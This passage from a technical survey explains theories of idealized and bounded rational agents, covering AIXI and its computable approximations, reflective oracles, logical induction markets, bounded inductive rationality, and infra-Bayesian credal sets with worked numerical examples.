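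For any computable policy, Leike and Hutter can construct a prior in which departing from the policy probably leads to disaster. AIXI then follows the policy as long as it expects more than a tiny reward from doing so. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of universal agents, calls this a "dogmatic prior". One proposed measure of intelligence is an agent's expected reward averaged over all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. Leike and Hutter found that AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum if the measure uses a different universal prior from AIXI's own. They concluded that this undermines all existing optimality results for AIXI.

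Ebtekar and colleagues address the choice of machine by including the learner's own knowledge, but this does not remove the problem of dogmatic priors. Their theorem compares predictors on the same data, whereas an agent with a dogmatic prior never collects the data that would correct it. A well-informed agent may be unlikely to start with such a prior, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

### What a computer can approximate

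Solomonoff's predictor is incomputable, and an argument that Hilary Putnam published in 1963 shows why every predictor this general must be. Given any computable predictor, we can build a sequence one bit at a time, each time computing the predictor's probabilities for the next bit and choosing a bit to which it assigns at most 1/2. The predictor never learns this sequence, which is computable because the predictor is. So no computable predictor can learn every computable sequence.

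Solomonoff's predictor is still limit computable. A computer can run more and more programs for longer and longer, printing an endless series of estimates that converges on the right probability. The estimates of M(x) only rise, but a prediction is the ratio of two such numbers, so its estimates can rise or fall, and no one can compute when they are close enough to stop. Sterkenburg observes that using a computable rule for when to stop produces a computable predictor, to which Putnam's argument applies.

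AIXI is harder to approximate. When two actions have exactly the same value, the one that ranks higher can keep changing forever as the estimates improve. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *On the Computability of AIXI* that AIXI is not even limit computable, but that a version which accepts any action whose value is within a small margin of the best is limit computable.

Under Solomonoff's prior, the probabilities of the next bit being 0 and being 1 can add up to less than 1, because some programs stop printing. Theorists accepted this because a computer can list all the hypotheses that allow such a shortfall, but cannot list all the computable hypotheses whose probabilities always add up to 1. Sterkenburg asked why anyone who had given up computability would not prefer a mixture of only the

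latter. In August 2026 Wyeth, in *An Anytime Algorithm for Mixing the Computable Measures*, proved that such a mixture can be limit computable, contrary to a conjecture by Hutter and Andrej Muchnik. By this measure, the mixture is no harder to compute than Solomonoff's prior.

### AIXItl and MC-AIXI

Hutter designed AIXItl, a computable relative of AIXI described in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*. It considers only programs of at most l bits that run for at most t steps per cycle. Each program must output an action and an estimate of the reward it will earn. Before acting, AIXItl searches through proofs up to a fixed length and keeps the programs that provably never overestimate their reward. In each cycle it runs all of these and takes the action of the one with the highest estimate. By this measure, it therefore does at least as well as any program within the limits whose estimates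 it can verify. Each cycle takes about t × 2^l steps. With a limit of 100 bits and one nanosecond per program, a single cycle could take 40 trillion years.

Joel Veness and colleagues took a more practical route in 2011. As Suwandi recounts, their agent, MC-AIXI, combines a context-tree mixture with Monte Carlo planning. A context tree predicts the next bit from the last few bits, and its shape determines how many of those bits it uses in each case. With up to five bits of context, there are 458,330 trees. Context-tree weighting averages over all of them, giving simpler trees more weight, but updates only six nodes for each new bit.

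MC-AIXI then replaces the alternating sums and maximisations with sampling. With two actions and two percepts, there are 4²⁰ possible futures over 20 cycles, about a trillion. MC-AIXI uses its mixture to simulate some of them, running more simulations for actions that have done well so far, and takes the action with the highest average reward.

Veness and colleagues tested the agent on small problems without giving it the rules. It came close to optimal play in noughts and crosses against a random opponent and in the three-card game Kuhn poker. It also improved at a version of Pac-Man in which it saw only part of the maze, but stayed well short of optimal play. The agent gains its speed by giving up universality, since a context tree cannot represent a pattern that depends on events further back than the tree's depth. AIXItl keeps more of the ideal's generality but can't be run in practice.

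### Trained networks as approximations

Neural networks offer a third way to approximate Solomonoff's predictor. A designer draws a world at random from a prior, generates a sequence from it, trains a network to predict the sequence, and repeats this many times. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, explain that the network with the lowest possible average surprise would predict exactly as the Bayesian mixture does. If the worlds came from Solomonoff's prior, that network would be Solomonoff's predictor. In 2024 Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues trained networks this way on the output of random programs of limited length and running time.

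Ebtekar and colleagues argue that AI systems trained on ordinary data also roughly approximate universal induction. Part of their evidence is other researchers' proof that a wide network with random weights is disproportionately likely to compute a function that a much narrower network could also compute. They concede that narrow networks are not the same as short programs, and that no one has shown whether the bias extends to short programs in general. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) rejects the comparison outright.

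Sterkenburg objects that the claim has little content, because for any computable predictor, one can choose a reference machine and limits on computation that make it an approximation of Solomonoff's predictor. He argues that studies finding a simplicity bias in networks are interesting, but that they identify one particular bias, and someone still has to work out which data it suits. This is a good objection to calling a network "approximately universal" without saying which mixture it approximates and how closely.

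Li and Teng assume that a predictor's average surprise exceeds the mixture's by at most η bits in total. Averaged over worlds by their prior weights, the extra prediction error is only of order η, but in a single world of complexity K it can be of order η × 2^K. For example, suppose a world's first few bits have a probability of only 2⁻¹⁵ under the mixture, and the predictor replaces the mixture's next 327 predictions in that world with coin tosses. Averaged over all worlds, this adds less than 0.01 bits of surprise, because that beginning is so rare. Inside that world, all 327 predictions are no better than chance. Li and Teng suggest that this helps to explain why trained models can do well on benchmarks and badly in rare situations.

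Acting makes the problem worse. A planner looks for actions with high predicted reward, so it favors situations where its model is too optimistic, which the training data may hardly have covered. Suwandi proves that the error can grow by a further factor κ, which measures how much more often a situation occurs when the agent acts than in the training data. If the right button is pressed one time in 1,000 in the training data and the agent always presses it, κ is 1,000 after one press and a million after two. The two factors do not always multiply, because only κ matters if nothing the agent has observed distinguishes the rare world from the others.

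### Putting AIXI inside its world

AIXI is separate from its environment, as Alexei is from his video game. It predicts its percepts but not its own actions, which it assumes will follow its plan. Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, gives the example of a robot cleaning up a nuclear site, where radiation in one room flips bits in the robot's memory and makes it misbehave. If AIXI controlled the robot, it would keep going back into the room, because each time it would assume that it would behave as planned.

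An obvious repair is to apply Solomonoff's prior to the whole history, including actions. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call the resulting agent joint AIXI and prove that it can fail in a simple world where each percept repeats the action before it. For some sequences of actions, its predictions never settle on this pattern. The proof assumes that an adversary picks the actions, and no one knows whether joint AIXI would ever pick such a sequence. Rescaling the probabilities so that they add to 1 fixes the problem for every deterministic computable environment. It is still unknown whether this also works in environments that involve chance.

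AIXI is harder to compute than any program it considers, so its hypotheses don't include its own behaviour. In 2015, Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano proposed a way round this problem, the reflective oracle. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions a program can't. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that can consult it. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) defines a query as a program, a history and a threshold p. The oracle answers whether the program's probability of printing 1, given that history, is above p. It must answer correctly unless the probability is exactly p, in which case it may answer at random.

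The oracle's random answers prevent a contradiction. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether its own probability of printing 1 is above 1/2, then prints 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Any definite answer would be wrong. But the oracle is allowed to answer randomly when the probability is exactly 1/2, and if it answers by tossing a fair coin, the program prints 1 with exactly that probability. When a program might never halt, the oracle also assigns the missing probability, so predictions always add up to 1.

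With such an oracle, a universal predictor can belong to its own class of hypotheses. Kusum uses this to show that the predictor learns regularities covering only part of a sequence, such as every even bit repeating the bit before, even if the remaining bits follow no computable pattern. Joint AIXI fails on sequences of this kind. The proof constructs a hypothesis that follows the regularity where it applies and copies the predictor's forecasts everywhere else. Because that hypothesis is in the class, the predictor can't do much worse than the hypothesis does. Because some reflective oracles are limit computable, Wyeth and Hutter regard reflective AIXI as a promising guide to approximating AIXI.

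Reflective oracles also help when several agents have to predict each other. A Bayesian player learns to predict its opponents if its prior gives some weight to their actual strategies, a condition called a grain of truth. Two ordinary AIXIs playing each other would both violate this condition, because neither is computable. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor, 2025) constructs a class of strategies that includes every computable strategy and the best responses of players whose priors cover the class. The construction assumes almost nothing about the game except that it is computable. When the players don't know the game, the guarantee of near-equilibrium play requires them to explore by sometimes acting on a randomly chosen hypothesis.

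Some recent agents predict their own actions along with everything else. Wyeth's version, self-reflective AIXI, can learn that the radioactive room makes it misbehave. But an agent unsure of its own future behaviour can be too cautious. Wyeth describes an agent that wants to swim to another island and swims well, but could also choose to sink once it is in the water. If it does not trust itself to swim, it never jumps in and never learns that it would have swum. Wyeth tried to prove that enough self-trust makes such an agent nearly optimal, but has since marked the proof as broken.

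*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) develops self-prediction for groups of agents. Each agent has a prior over whole universes that include the agent itself. A universe of similar agents has a shorter description than one of unrelated agents, so a Solomonoff-style prior leads an agent to treat its own choices as evidence about others' choices. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. An agent facing an exact copy of itself can reason that the copy will make the same choice, and so cooperate.

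Meulemans and colleagues prove that if the agents' priors contain a grain of truth, their play converges to an approximate equilibrium in which each agent acts nearly optimally given its own beliefs. They use reflective oracles to construct universal agents that meet this condition. The equilibrium depends on what the agents believe would happen if they acted differently, and those beliefs can stay wrong if no agent ever tries the alternative, as with AIXI and the right-hand button. The proof also assumes agents with unlimited computing power, which would have no use for a calculator or a scratchpad, as Wyeth remarks of AIXI.

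## Reasoners that no efficient bettor can exploit

AIXI has unlimited computing power, so it never has to guess the result of a calculation, but a bounded reasoner often does. Bayes' rule doesn't help it with mathematics. By the Dutch book standard, even a sensible price for a ticket on a digit of π is incoherent.

The philosophers Ian Hacking (1967) and Ellery Eells (1990) wanted a weaker version of this standard that a reasoner could meet without knowing all of mathematics. In 2016, Garrabrant and colleagues defined one precisely by limiting the bettor's computing time. A reasoner may lose money to someone who has done an enormous calculation, but no strategy that a computer can work out quickly should win unlimited money from the reasoner while risking only a limited amount. They call a reasoner that meets this weaker standard a logical inductor.

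### A market in mathematical sentences

Logical induction treats credences as prices. Each mathematical sentence has a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. If the reasoner's credence in a sentence is 0.3 on some day, anyone may buy or sell its share for 30 cents that day.

Meanwhile, a slow deductive process, such as a program that searches for proofs, adds to a list of proved sentences. By day n, the list might contain every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. A good reasoner should do better than wait for sentences to appear on this list.

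The bettors, or traders, are programs that read the prices and place orders each day. A trader is efficient if the time it takes to compute its strategy for day n grows no faster than some polynomial in n, such as n² or n³. Traders therefore have more time to compute on later days. The theory would also work with a tighter limit, but the resulting reasoner would be faster and less capable.

Most sentences are unproved on any given day, so it is unclear how much a trader's shares are worth. Garrabrant and colleagues value them in every plausible world, meaning every way of labelling sentences true or false that fits the proved ones under the rules for "and", "or" and "not". A trader exploits the market if, across all days and plausible worlds, these valuations never fall below some fixed amount but can rise without limit. A logical inductor is a market that no efficient trader exploits.

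Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and the deductive process proves the sentence on day 10. A trader who buys one share a day has at most $5 at risk before the proof. After the proof, the trader gains 50 cents a day, so its total profit grows without limit and it exploits the market.

Traders can also profit from sentences that nobody ever proves. Suppose a trader pays $5 for ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents. If the process proves "A or B", the shares are worth at least $10 in every plausible world, even if neither A nor B is ever proved. A trader can correct an inconsistency like this without knowing what A and B mean.

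The floor excludes traders who merely take large risks. A trader who bought a fairly priced share in a different unproved sentence every day could gain without limit in a world where all the sentences were true. But it would lose without limit in a world where they were all false, so it would not count as an exploiter.

### Setting prices that no trader can beat

It is not obvious that such a market can exist, because traders respond to prices and the prices must account for that response. Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that simulates the traders before setting each day's prices. The algorithm works only if a small change in price causes a small change in a trader's orders.

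Suppose two traders are interested in a sentence. One orders 3 × (0.5 − price) shares and the other orders 0.1 − price, where the price is in dollars and a negative order is a sale. At 40 cents, the first buys 0.3 of a share, the second sells 0.3, and the orders cancel. If traders could change their orders abruptly, there might be no price at which the orders cancel. For example, a lone trader who buys one share below 50 cents and sells one at 50 cents or above is buying or selling at every price.

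When there are many sentences, a rule can raise the price of each one the traders on balance want to buy and lower the price of each one they on balance want to sell, while keeping all prices between $0 and $1. If the rule is continuous, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that it leaves at least one list of prices unchanged. At those prices, the traders as a group buy only at $1 and sell only at $0, so they can't profit, whatever turns out to be true. The algorithm searches for prices close enough to these that the group can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n, which keeps its total gains from ever exceeding $1.

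There are infinitely many efficient traders, so the algorithm brings in one more each day. It also has to keep any one trader's losses from outweighing the others' gains. For each trader k and each whole number b, it makes a copy that trades on a budget of b dollars, scaling down any order that could lose more. It then multiplies that copy's orders by 2^(−k−b). The weighted budgets of all the copies add up to $2, which is the most the group can lose.

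No efficient trader can exploit the market. If one could, a copy of it with a large enough budget would gain without limit. The other copies could lose at most $2 in total, so the group would also gain without limit. But the prices limit the group's gains to $1.

### The price of a digit of π

For example, a computer can find the nth digit of π in time polynomial in n, so an efficient trader could calculate each day's digit. The price of "the nth digit of π is a 7" on day n would therefore have to be close to $1 if the sentence was true and close to $0 if it was false.

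Garrabrant and colleagues therefore use digits much further out, taking the position of day n's digit from the Ackermann function, which grows extremely fast. The first three positions are 3, 7 and 61, and the fourth is too large to write out. They assume that no efficient method predicts these digits better than chance, so 7s make up a tenth of any endless selection of them that an efficient trader could make.

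Now suppose the day's new sentence is repeatedly priced below 9 cents. A trader can buy a share each time. One share in ten pays $1, so the average share returns 10 cents and costs less than 9. After 10,000 purchases the trader has spent less than $900 and received about $1,000.

This trader needs two adjustments before it satisfies the definition:

- It has to limit its risk. If it bought a share every day, it could build up any number of unsettled shares, all of which might prove worthless. So it waits for the deductive process to settle one share before it buys another. The wait may be astronomically long, but the definition sets no deadline.
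- It has to change its orders gradually. It buys a full share at 9 cents or less, and a smaller and smaller fraction as the price rises to 9.5 cents, where it stops.

This trader still gains at least half a cent a share on average, so it exploits any market whose price keeps falling below 9 cents. A logical inductor's price can therefore fall below 9 cents on only finitely many days. Another trader can sell whenever the price is above 11 cents, collecting at least 11 cents a share and paying out 10 on average. The same argument works for any margin, so the price on day n must approach 10 cents as n grows. The price of each particular digit later moves to $0 or $1, once the deductive process has settled it.

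### Patterns learned ahead of proof

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, emphasise that many features of good reasoning follow from this single criterion. Most of the proofs, like the π example, show that some efficient trader could exploit a market that lacked the feature.

One such feature is convergence. If the price of a sentence kept swinging from below 40 cents to above 60, a trader could buy low, sell high and gain over 20 cents on every swing. So every price settles down, and the final prices obey the rules of probability. A logical inductor therefore approaches logical omniscience by thinking forever and does not need it at the start.

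The axioms of arithmetic leave some sentences undecided, and the final prices of these sentences lie strictly between $0 and $1. If the price of one fell towards zero, a trader could buy a share at 50 cents, another at 25 cents, and so on. It would collect an unlimited number of shares for a total of $1, and there would always be a plausible world in which they all paid out.

By a similar argument, if sentences describe a sequence of bits that the axioms don't mention, a logical inductor's final prices give every string of bits at least a fixed fraction of its probability under Solomonoff's prior. With enough time to think, a logical inductor therefore learns from data about as well as Solomonoff's predictor, and it can also reason about mathematics.

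One theorem shows that a logical inductor can learn a pattern long before anyone could prove the individual cases. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but there is no general proof of this, and running it on the nth input takes vastly more than n days. The sentence "the output for input n is 0, 1 or 2" is quick to write down and can be proved by running the program. A logical inductor's price for this sentence on day n approaches $1 as n grows. Otherwise, a trader could keep buying cheap shares and waiting for them to pay out.

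Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy coming to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims after checking enough of them. A logical inductor also learns how claims relate to each other. Its prices for the three possible outputs come to add up to $1, even while it can't tell which output is correct.

Logical inductors are also well calibrated, in that about 80% of the sentences they price at around 80 cents are true, as long as that proportion settles down in the long run. It may not settle if sentences come in ever larger blocks that are true or false together. Suppose each block depends on whether some remote digit of π is even. The right credence for each sentence is 0.5, but a reasoner who gave them all 0.5 would look badly calibrated after a billion true ones in a row.

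Philosophers have asked that a reasoner approach certainty about a general claim as it checks more and more cases and finds them all true. Garrabrant and colleagues note that no computable method can do this for every such claim and also have consistent beliefs in the limit.

### Trusting one's later beliefs

A logical inductor's prices are the output of a program, so some mathematical sentences are about those prices. One such sentence is true exactly when its own price on day n is below 80 cents. If the price were clearly below 80 cents, the sentence would be true and traders would buy, and if it were clearly above, they would sell. The price therefore approaches 80 cents as n grows, and ends up so close that no efficient trader can profit from guessing which side it will fall on. Traders must change their orders gradually as prices change, which prevents a contradiction, much as random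 answers do for a reflective oracle.

Logical inductors also learn to predict their own later credences. On average, the credence they expect to have in a sentence later is close to the one they have now, so they never expect to be talked into something they could already believe. A stronger result, which Garrabrant and colleagues call self-trust, is roughly

P_now(φ | P_later(φ) > p) ≳ p,

where φ is a sentence and ≳ means "at least, up to an error that shrinks to zero". Suppose a logical inductor considers φ unlikely but learns that it will later be more than 95% sure of it. It then raises its present credence to about 95% or more.

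The reasoner should not defer like this on every sentence. For example, a sentence φ might be true exactly when the later credence in φ is below 0.5. If the reasoner learns that this credence will be exactly 0.5, it should conclude that φ is false. The full theorem allows for this by replacing the sharp condition "above p" with a gradual one.

Gödel and others showed that systems which accept only formal proofs can't have strong forms of self-trust. A logical inductor can trust itself more because it learns from experience. If arithmetic is consistent, then for any computable function f, however fast it grows, a logical inductor becomes confident on day n that no contradiction has a proof shorter than f(n). It never becomes certain that there is no contradiction.

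Self-trust in this sense means trusting that one's later beliefs will be accurate. An agent might also doubt that it will act well later, and accurate beliefs do not remove that doubt. *Agents Can Get Stuck in Self-distrusting Equilibria* treats an agent's successive selves as players in a game, without using logical induction. One of its characters, Dean, stays up late because he doesn't believe that tomorrow's Dean would work hard even after a good night's sleep. In the formal model, all the selves share the same goal. Each correctly predicts what the later ones will do and chooses its best action given that, but together they can still do badly.

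For example, suppose each day's self can take 0, 1 or 2 points, and each day's points count for 90% as much as those of the day before. Every self takes 1 point if all earlier selves did, and 0 otherwise. Taking 1 point today is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 points in total. Taking 2 points today is worth only 2, because every later self will then take 0. So each self takes 1 point, although taking 2 every day would be worth 20.

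This example relies on a threat that the later selves have no reason to carry out. Game theorists often exclude such threats, but *Agents Can Get Stuck in Self-distrusting Equilibria* points out that people sometimes punish others even when doing so harms themselves. It suggests that people avoid bad routines by maintaining an identity. For instance, a recovering alcoholic stays sober because sobriety is part of who they are, not because they calculate how one drink would change their predictions about themselves. This explanation is psychologically plausible but has not been proved mathematically.

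### The price of the guarantee

All these results concern the long run. If someone set every price to zero on day 23, the market would still be a logical inductor, because traders could make only a limited profit from that one day. The results therefore don't determine whether 10 cents is the right price for a particular digit on a particular day.

There is also no general way to calculate how long a provable sentence's price will take to settle near $1. Suppose a formula gave, for every provable sentence and every margin, a day after which the price would stay within that margin of $1. One could then test whether any sentence was provable by searching for a proof while checking whether the price was ever outside a margin after the day given for it. One of these searches would always succeed, since the price of an unprovable sentence stays below $1 by some margin. But logicians have shown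 that no method can decide, for every sentence, whether it is provable, so no such formula exists.

The algorithm is also far too slow to use. To enforce the budgets, it checks every plausible way of labelling the traded sentences true or false, and 100 unrelated sentences can be labelled in 2¹⁰⁰ ways, or about 10³⁰. It then finds prices by trying one list of prices after another. It has no way to focus on the sentences that matter for a decision.

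Garrabrant and colleagues accept that their algorithm is impractical, and compare it to Solomonoff's predictor, which is also impractical. The predictor's basic method is to consult many experts, reward accuracy and penalise complexity, and practical versions of this are now common in statistics and machine learning. The researchers hope that logical induction will lead to practical methods too.

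Such descendants would probably not be easy to train. Most machine learning today improves a network by making many small changes to its numbers, each slightly reducing its error. Solomonoff's predictor has a natural counterpart that can be trained this way, a network that predicts the next symbol, but logical induction has no obvious one. Its traders come from a list of separate programs, and a small change to a program rarely makes it slightly better. Trained agents might instead learn to do logic as people do with pencil and paper, without a market built into the way they form beliefs.

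The standard may also be too demanding. It requires a logical inductor to learn every pattern that an efficient trader could use, including the ordinary digits of π. A sensible person would give each possible value a 10% chance for most of those digits and never compute them. Savage similarly complained that a calculation can take more effort than the prize is worth. Considering only traders with short programs might make the standard less demanding, but not for π, since a short program can compute its digits. A tighter limit on computing time would help with π, but the reasoner would also miss more patterns that are useful.

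### From credences to choices

A logical inductor has credences but doesn't act on them. The obvious way to turn it into an agent, having it take whichever action has the highest expected payoff according to its prices, can fail when the choice is between $5 and $10. Suppose the traders with the most influence predict a bad result from taking the $10. The agent then takes the $5, so their prediction is never tested and they never lose money on it.

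Whether this happens can depend on the order in which the algorithm lists its traders, because earlier traders carry more weight. One recent proposal for a descriptive theory of agents treats this as a strength of logical induction. There, an action is something that happens because the agent believes it will, and a goal is an outcome that the agent thinks is likely and that depends on its actions. On this view, the order of the traders determines the agent's character, so an agent that always takes the $5 simply prefers it.

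This would explain preferences without adding a utility function. But it makes it hard to say that an agent has ever made a mistake, as does assigning utilities to whole histories. Another problem is that if choosing consists of being unsure what one will do, a logical inductor gradually stops choosing as its prices settle.

A theory from 2023 called bounded inductive rationality takes the other view, that the agent should find out what the $10 would bring. It describes an agent that faces an endless series of decisions. Each time, the agent picks an option and estimates the reward it will get. A hypothesis is an efficient program that recommends an option and promises a reward. The theory makes two demands:

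- In the long run, the agent's estimates must not exceed its rewards on average.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must test it infinitely often by following its advice. The agent can go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in these tests keep falling short of the promises, by a total that grows without limit.

One hypothesis recommends taking the $10 and promises a reward of $10. The agent receives that amount in every test, so it can't go on estimating less than $10. It also can't go on estimating more than it receives, so it must take the $10 on all but a vanishing fraction of occasions.

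The same reasoning explains how these agents value lotteries. Suppose the agent repeatedly chooses between a sure 8 cents and a ticket that pays $1 if it correctly names a remote digit of π. A hypothesis that recommends the ticket and promises 9 cents does better than it promised, because the tickets taken in its tests pay 10 cents on average. So the agent learns to take the ticket. If the sure payment were 12 cents, it would learn to take that instead. In general, such agents come to value a lottery at its expected reward if it is random or looks random to every efficient program.

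The agent thus learns by testing to maximise expected reward, so the theory does not need the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. But it takes the rewards as given numbers, so those numbers must already reflect any dislike of risk.

The theory also applies to games, where an agent's surroundings include other agents trying to predict it. In game theory, "folk theorems" show that repeated play can support a wide range of outcomes. In the version for these agents, play can converge to essentially any pattern that gives each player more than it could guarantee alone.

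Take a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and mutual defection gives each 1, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator 0. A player can guarantee only 1, so lasting cooperation is possible. This is compatible with the demand for testing, even though a hypothesis that recommends defection can promise 4, because the agent's tests may fall on rounds when the other player defects too. Each test then yields 1 instead of the promised 4. The tests can be rare enough to have almost no effect on the average reward.

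Cooperation of this kind depends on the timing of the tests, so the theory allows it but doesn't predict it. Testing can also be dangerous. The theory assumes that an agent can always try an option, learn from a bad result and go on to the next decision. If one option leads to permanent misery, an agent that must test every promise of high reward will eventually choose it.

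## Learners whose models leave out part of the world

AIXI considers every computable world, but a bounded agent is smaller than its world, so it can't use a hypothesis that describes that world exactly. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician at the Technion in Israel, and her collaborator Alexander Appel think the ideal for such agents should be a learning guarantee, a theorem that the agent will eventually do well in any world of some broad kind, even if it can never model that world completely. Kosoy calls this programme the learning-theoretic agenda. Its best-known product is infra-Bayesianism, in which a hypothesis can describe part of the world and leave the rest open.

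### When no hypothesis is true

Theorems about Bayesian learners converging on the truth usually assume realizability, meaning that the true environment is among the learner's hypotheses. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, the opening part of an introduction by Brittany Gelb, gives an example where this assumption fails. A learner watches a coin and assumes that every flip has the same unknown chance of heads, with all values equally likely beforehand. After h heads in n flips, it predicts heads with probability (h + 1)/(n + 2). If the flips strictly alternate, the prediction settles at 1/2, which misses the pattern but is as good as any of the learner's hypotheses.

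Now suppose the coin gives 1 head, then 2 tails, 4 heads, 8 tails and so on. The first 31 flips include 21 heads, so the learner predicts heads with probability 0.67, but the next 32 flips are all tails. By the end of that run the probability has dropped to 0.34, and the next 64 flips are all heads. A learner who always guesses the likelier side is wrong on about a third of flips forever, while guessing that each flip will match the last one would produce only one mistake per run. The mixture's surprise still stays close to that of its best hypothesis, but all of its hypotheses predict this sequence badly.

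Agents that act can do worse. In *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, David Matolcsi describes an agent with a good action that loses no points and a bad action that loses, say, one point. Under all its hypotheses, each observation is a random draw that depends only on the current action. The agent plays the bad action for as long as the observations alternate perfectly between 0 and 1, and switches to the good one at the first exception. Under any of these hypotheses the alternation soon breaks, so the agent loses little more than two points on average. This makes it an excellent learner by the usual standard of low regret, but in a world where the observations really do alternate, it plays the bad action forever.

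Matolcsi grants that this policy is contrived, but an agent that minimises expected loss under its prior can also go wrong. Suppose its observations spell out, in Morse code, a promise of a long-lasting reward if it keeps taking the bad action until a certain round. The reward doesn't come, and the agent instead receives an apology and a promise of a later reward. With an unlucky prior, the agent obeys for a sizeable part of its life, because the only hypotheses it has that predict such messages are ones in which the latest promise is true.

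A wider set of hypotheses would help in these cases, but an agent cannot run a hypothesis that needs more computation than the agent has. One of Gelb's commenters objected that an agent can learn without running its hypotheses. Suppose a black box computes either the size of the largest group of points in a network that are all connected to each other, or the size of the largest group with no connections between them. Both are infeasible to compute for large networks. But a learner can tell which one the box computes by submitting a network of n points that are all connected to each other, because the box will output n in the first case and 1 in the second. Someone replied in the same discussion that such cases are rare, and that it is implausible that anyone could specify a set of hypotheses that is feasible to learn and also contains an exact description of the universe. This is convincing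 for agents in the physical world, but it does not apply to an agent that only plays chess.

### Credal sets and Ellsberg's urn

An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a credal set, a set of probability distributions that also contains every mixture of its members. The agent values a policy at its lowest expected utility over the set, and chooses the policy for which this worst case is best:

value of π = min over μ in the set of E_μ[utility of π].

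The standard illustration is an urn that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. It holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball, and a winning bet pays $90. The number of black balls, b, can be anything from 0 to 60.

| The bet wins if the ball is | Expected value in dollars | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| red | 30 | $30 |
| black | b | $0 |
| red or yellow | 90 − b | $30 |
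| black or yellow | 60 | $60 |

The agent prefers a bet on red to a bet on black, and a bet on "black or yellow" to a bet on "red or yellow". Many people choose the same way, but no single set of credences can explain both preferences. The first requires red to be more likely than black, and the second requires the reverse, since yellow wins either way. A Bayesian who considers black and yellow equally likely is indifferent in both cases.

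The rule applies to policies, which can include coin tosses. An agent that tosses a fair coin to choose between black and yellow has an expected value of b/2 + (60 − b)/2 = $30 whatever the urn contains, the same as for red.

Gelb uses a bet against a skilled predictor, Omega, to argue that the worst case can deserve this attention. Omega asks one of two yes-or-no questions, whose four combinations of answers are equally likely. A correct answer earns $1.10 and a wrong one costs $1. Bob, a Bayesian, assumes that Omega's choice of question has nothing to do with his answers, so the bet looks favourable to him. But Omega foresees how Bob would answer each question. Three-quarters of the time, Bob would get at least one wrong, and Omega can ask him that one. Bob's expected result is therefore 0.25 × 1.10 − 0.75 × 1, a loss of 47.5 cents.

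Bob loses to a better-informed opponent, and Gustafsson would not count those losses against Bob's rationality. But Bob also fails to learn from them, since Omega can adjust to any new pattern in his answers. Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, has a credal set that includes every way Omega might choose the question. Any fixed pair of answers loses money in the worst case, so she declines to bet. If Omega cannot foresee a coin toss, Ingrid can instead answer at random and earn 5 cents a question on average.

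### Updating without abandoning a plan

Credal sets are older than infra-Bayesianism, and how to update them is a long-standing problem. Suppose the agent must choose between betting on "black or yellow" and "red or yellow", but first learns whether the ball is yellow. If it is, both bets win. If it isn't, the agent is choosing between black and red. Before learning anything about the ball, the agent's best plan is to choose black if the ball isn't yellow. The whole policy is then worth $60 in the worst case, compared with $30 if it chooses red.

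The obvious method is to apply Bayes' rule to every distribution in the set. Once the agent learns that the ball is not yellow, the chance of red is 30/(30 + b), which lies between 1/3 and 1, and the chance of black lies between 0 and 2/3. In the worst case, a bet on red is now worth $30 and a bet on black is worth nothing, so the agent breaks its plan and switches to red.

Infra-Bayesianism avoids this by also recording, for each distribution, the probability it gave the news and the expected winnings from the outcomes the news ruled out. With b black balls, the yellow outcomes contribute 60 − b dollars to the expected value of either bet. Choosing black adds b dollars, for a total of $60 whatever b is. Choosing red adds $30, for a total of 90 − b dollars, which may be as low as $30, so the agent sticks with black. In general, each distribution is replaced by a set of weights, which need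 not add up to 1, and a constant for the outcomes that did not happen.

The drawback of this consistency is that the agent's response to news depends on what it would have earned had the news been different, which breaks Gustafsson's separability principle. The agent also cannot update its beliefs without consulting its goals. Appel and Kosoy, writing as Diffractor and Vanessa, accept this in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020) and present it as a natural route to updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before seeing anything.

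*Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, the full version of Gelb's introduction, applies the theory to repeated versions of Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts $1 million in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave a visible $1,000 behind. Infra-Bayesian agents do well in such problems under a condition called pseudocausality, which roughly means that the payoff doesn't depend on what the agent would do in situations that never arise.

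### What the agent can count on

The usual definition of regret compares an agent with the best policy for the true environment. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, use a comparison that partial hypotheses can support. For a hypothesis M, let v(M) be the highest average reward that any action guarantees if M is true. Regret after T rounds is then

T × v(M) − expected total reward,

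in the least favourable environment that M allows.

Suppose a stranger refills Ellsberg's urn every day, and the agent bets on one colour. One hypothesis is only that 30 of the 90 balls are red, so betting on red guarantees $30 a day on average. A second is that at least 40 are also black, so betting on black guarantees $40. If both are true, an agent with low regret against each must average close to $40 or more in the long run, even if the stranger studies its past bets before choosing how many black balls to put in. If the stranger always puts in 60 black balls, the agent could average $60 a day, but it is guaranteed only $40 unless it also has a more specific hypothesis.

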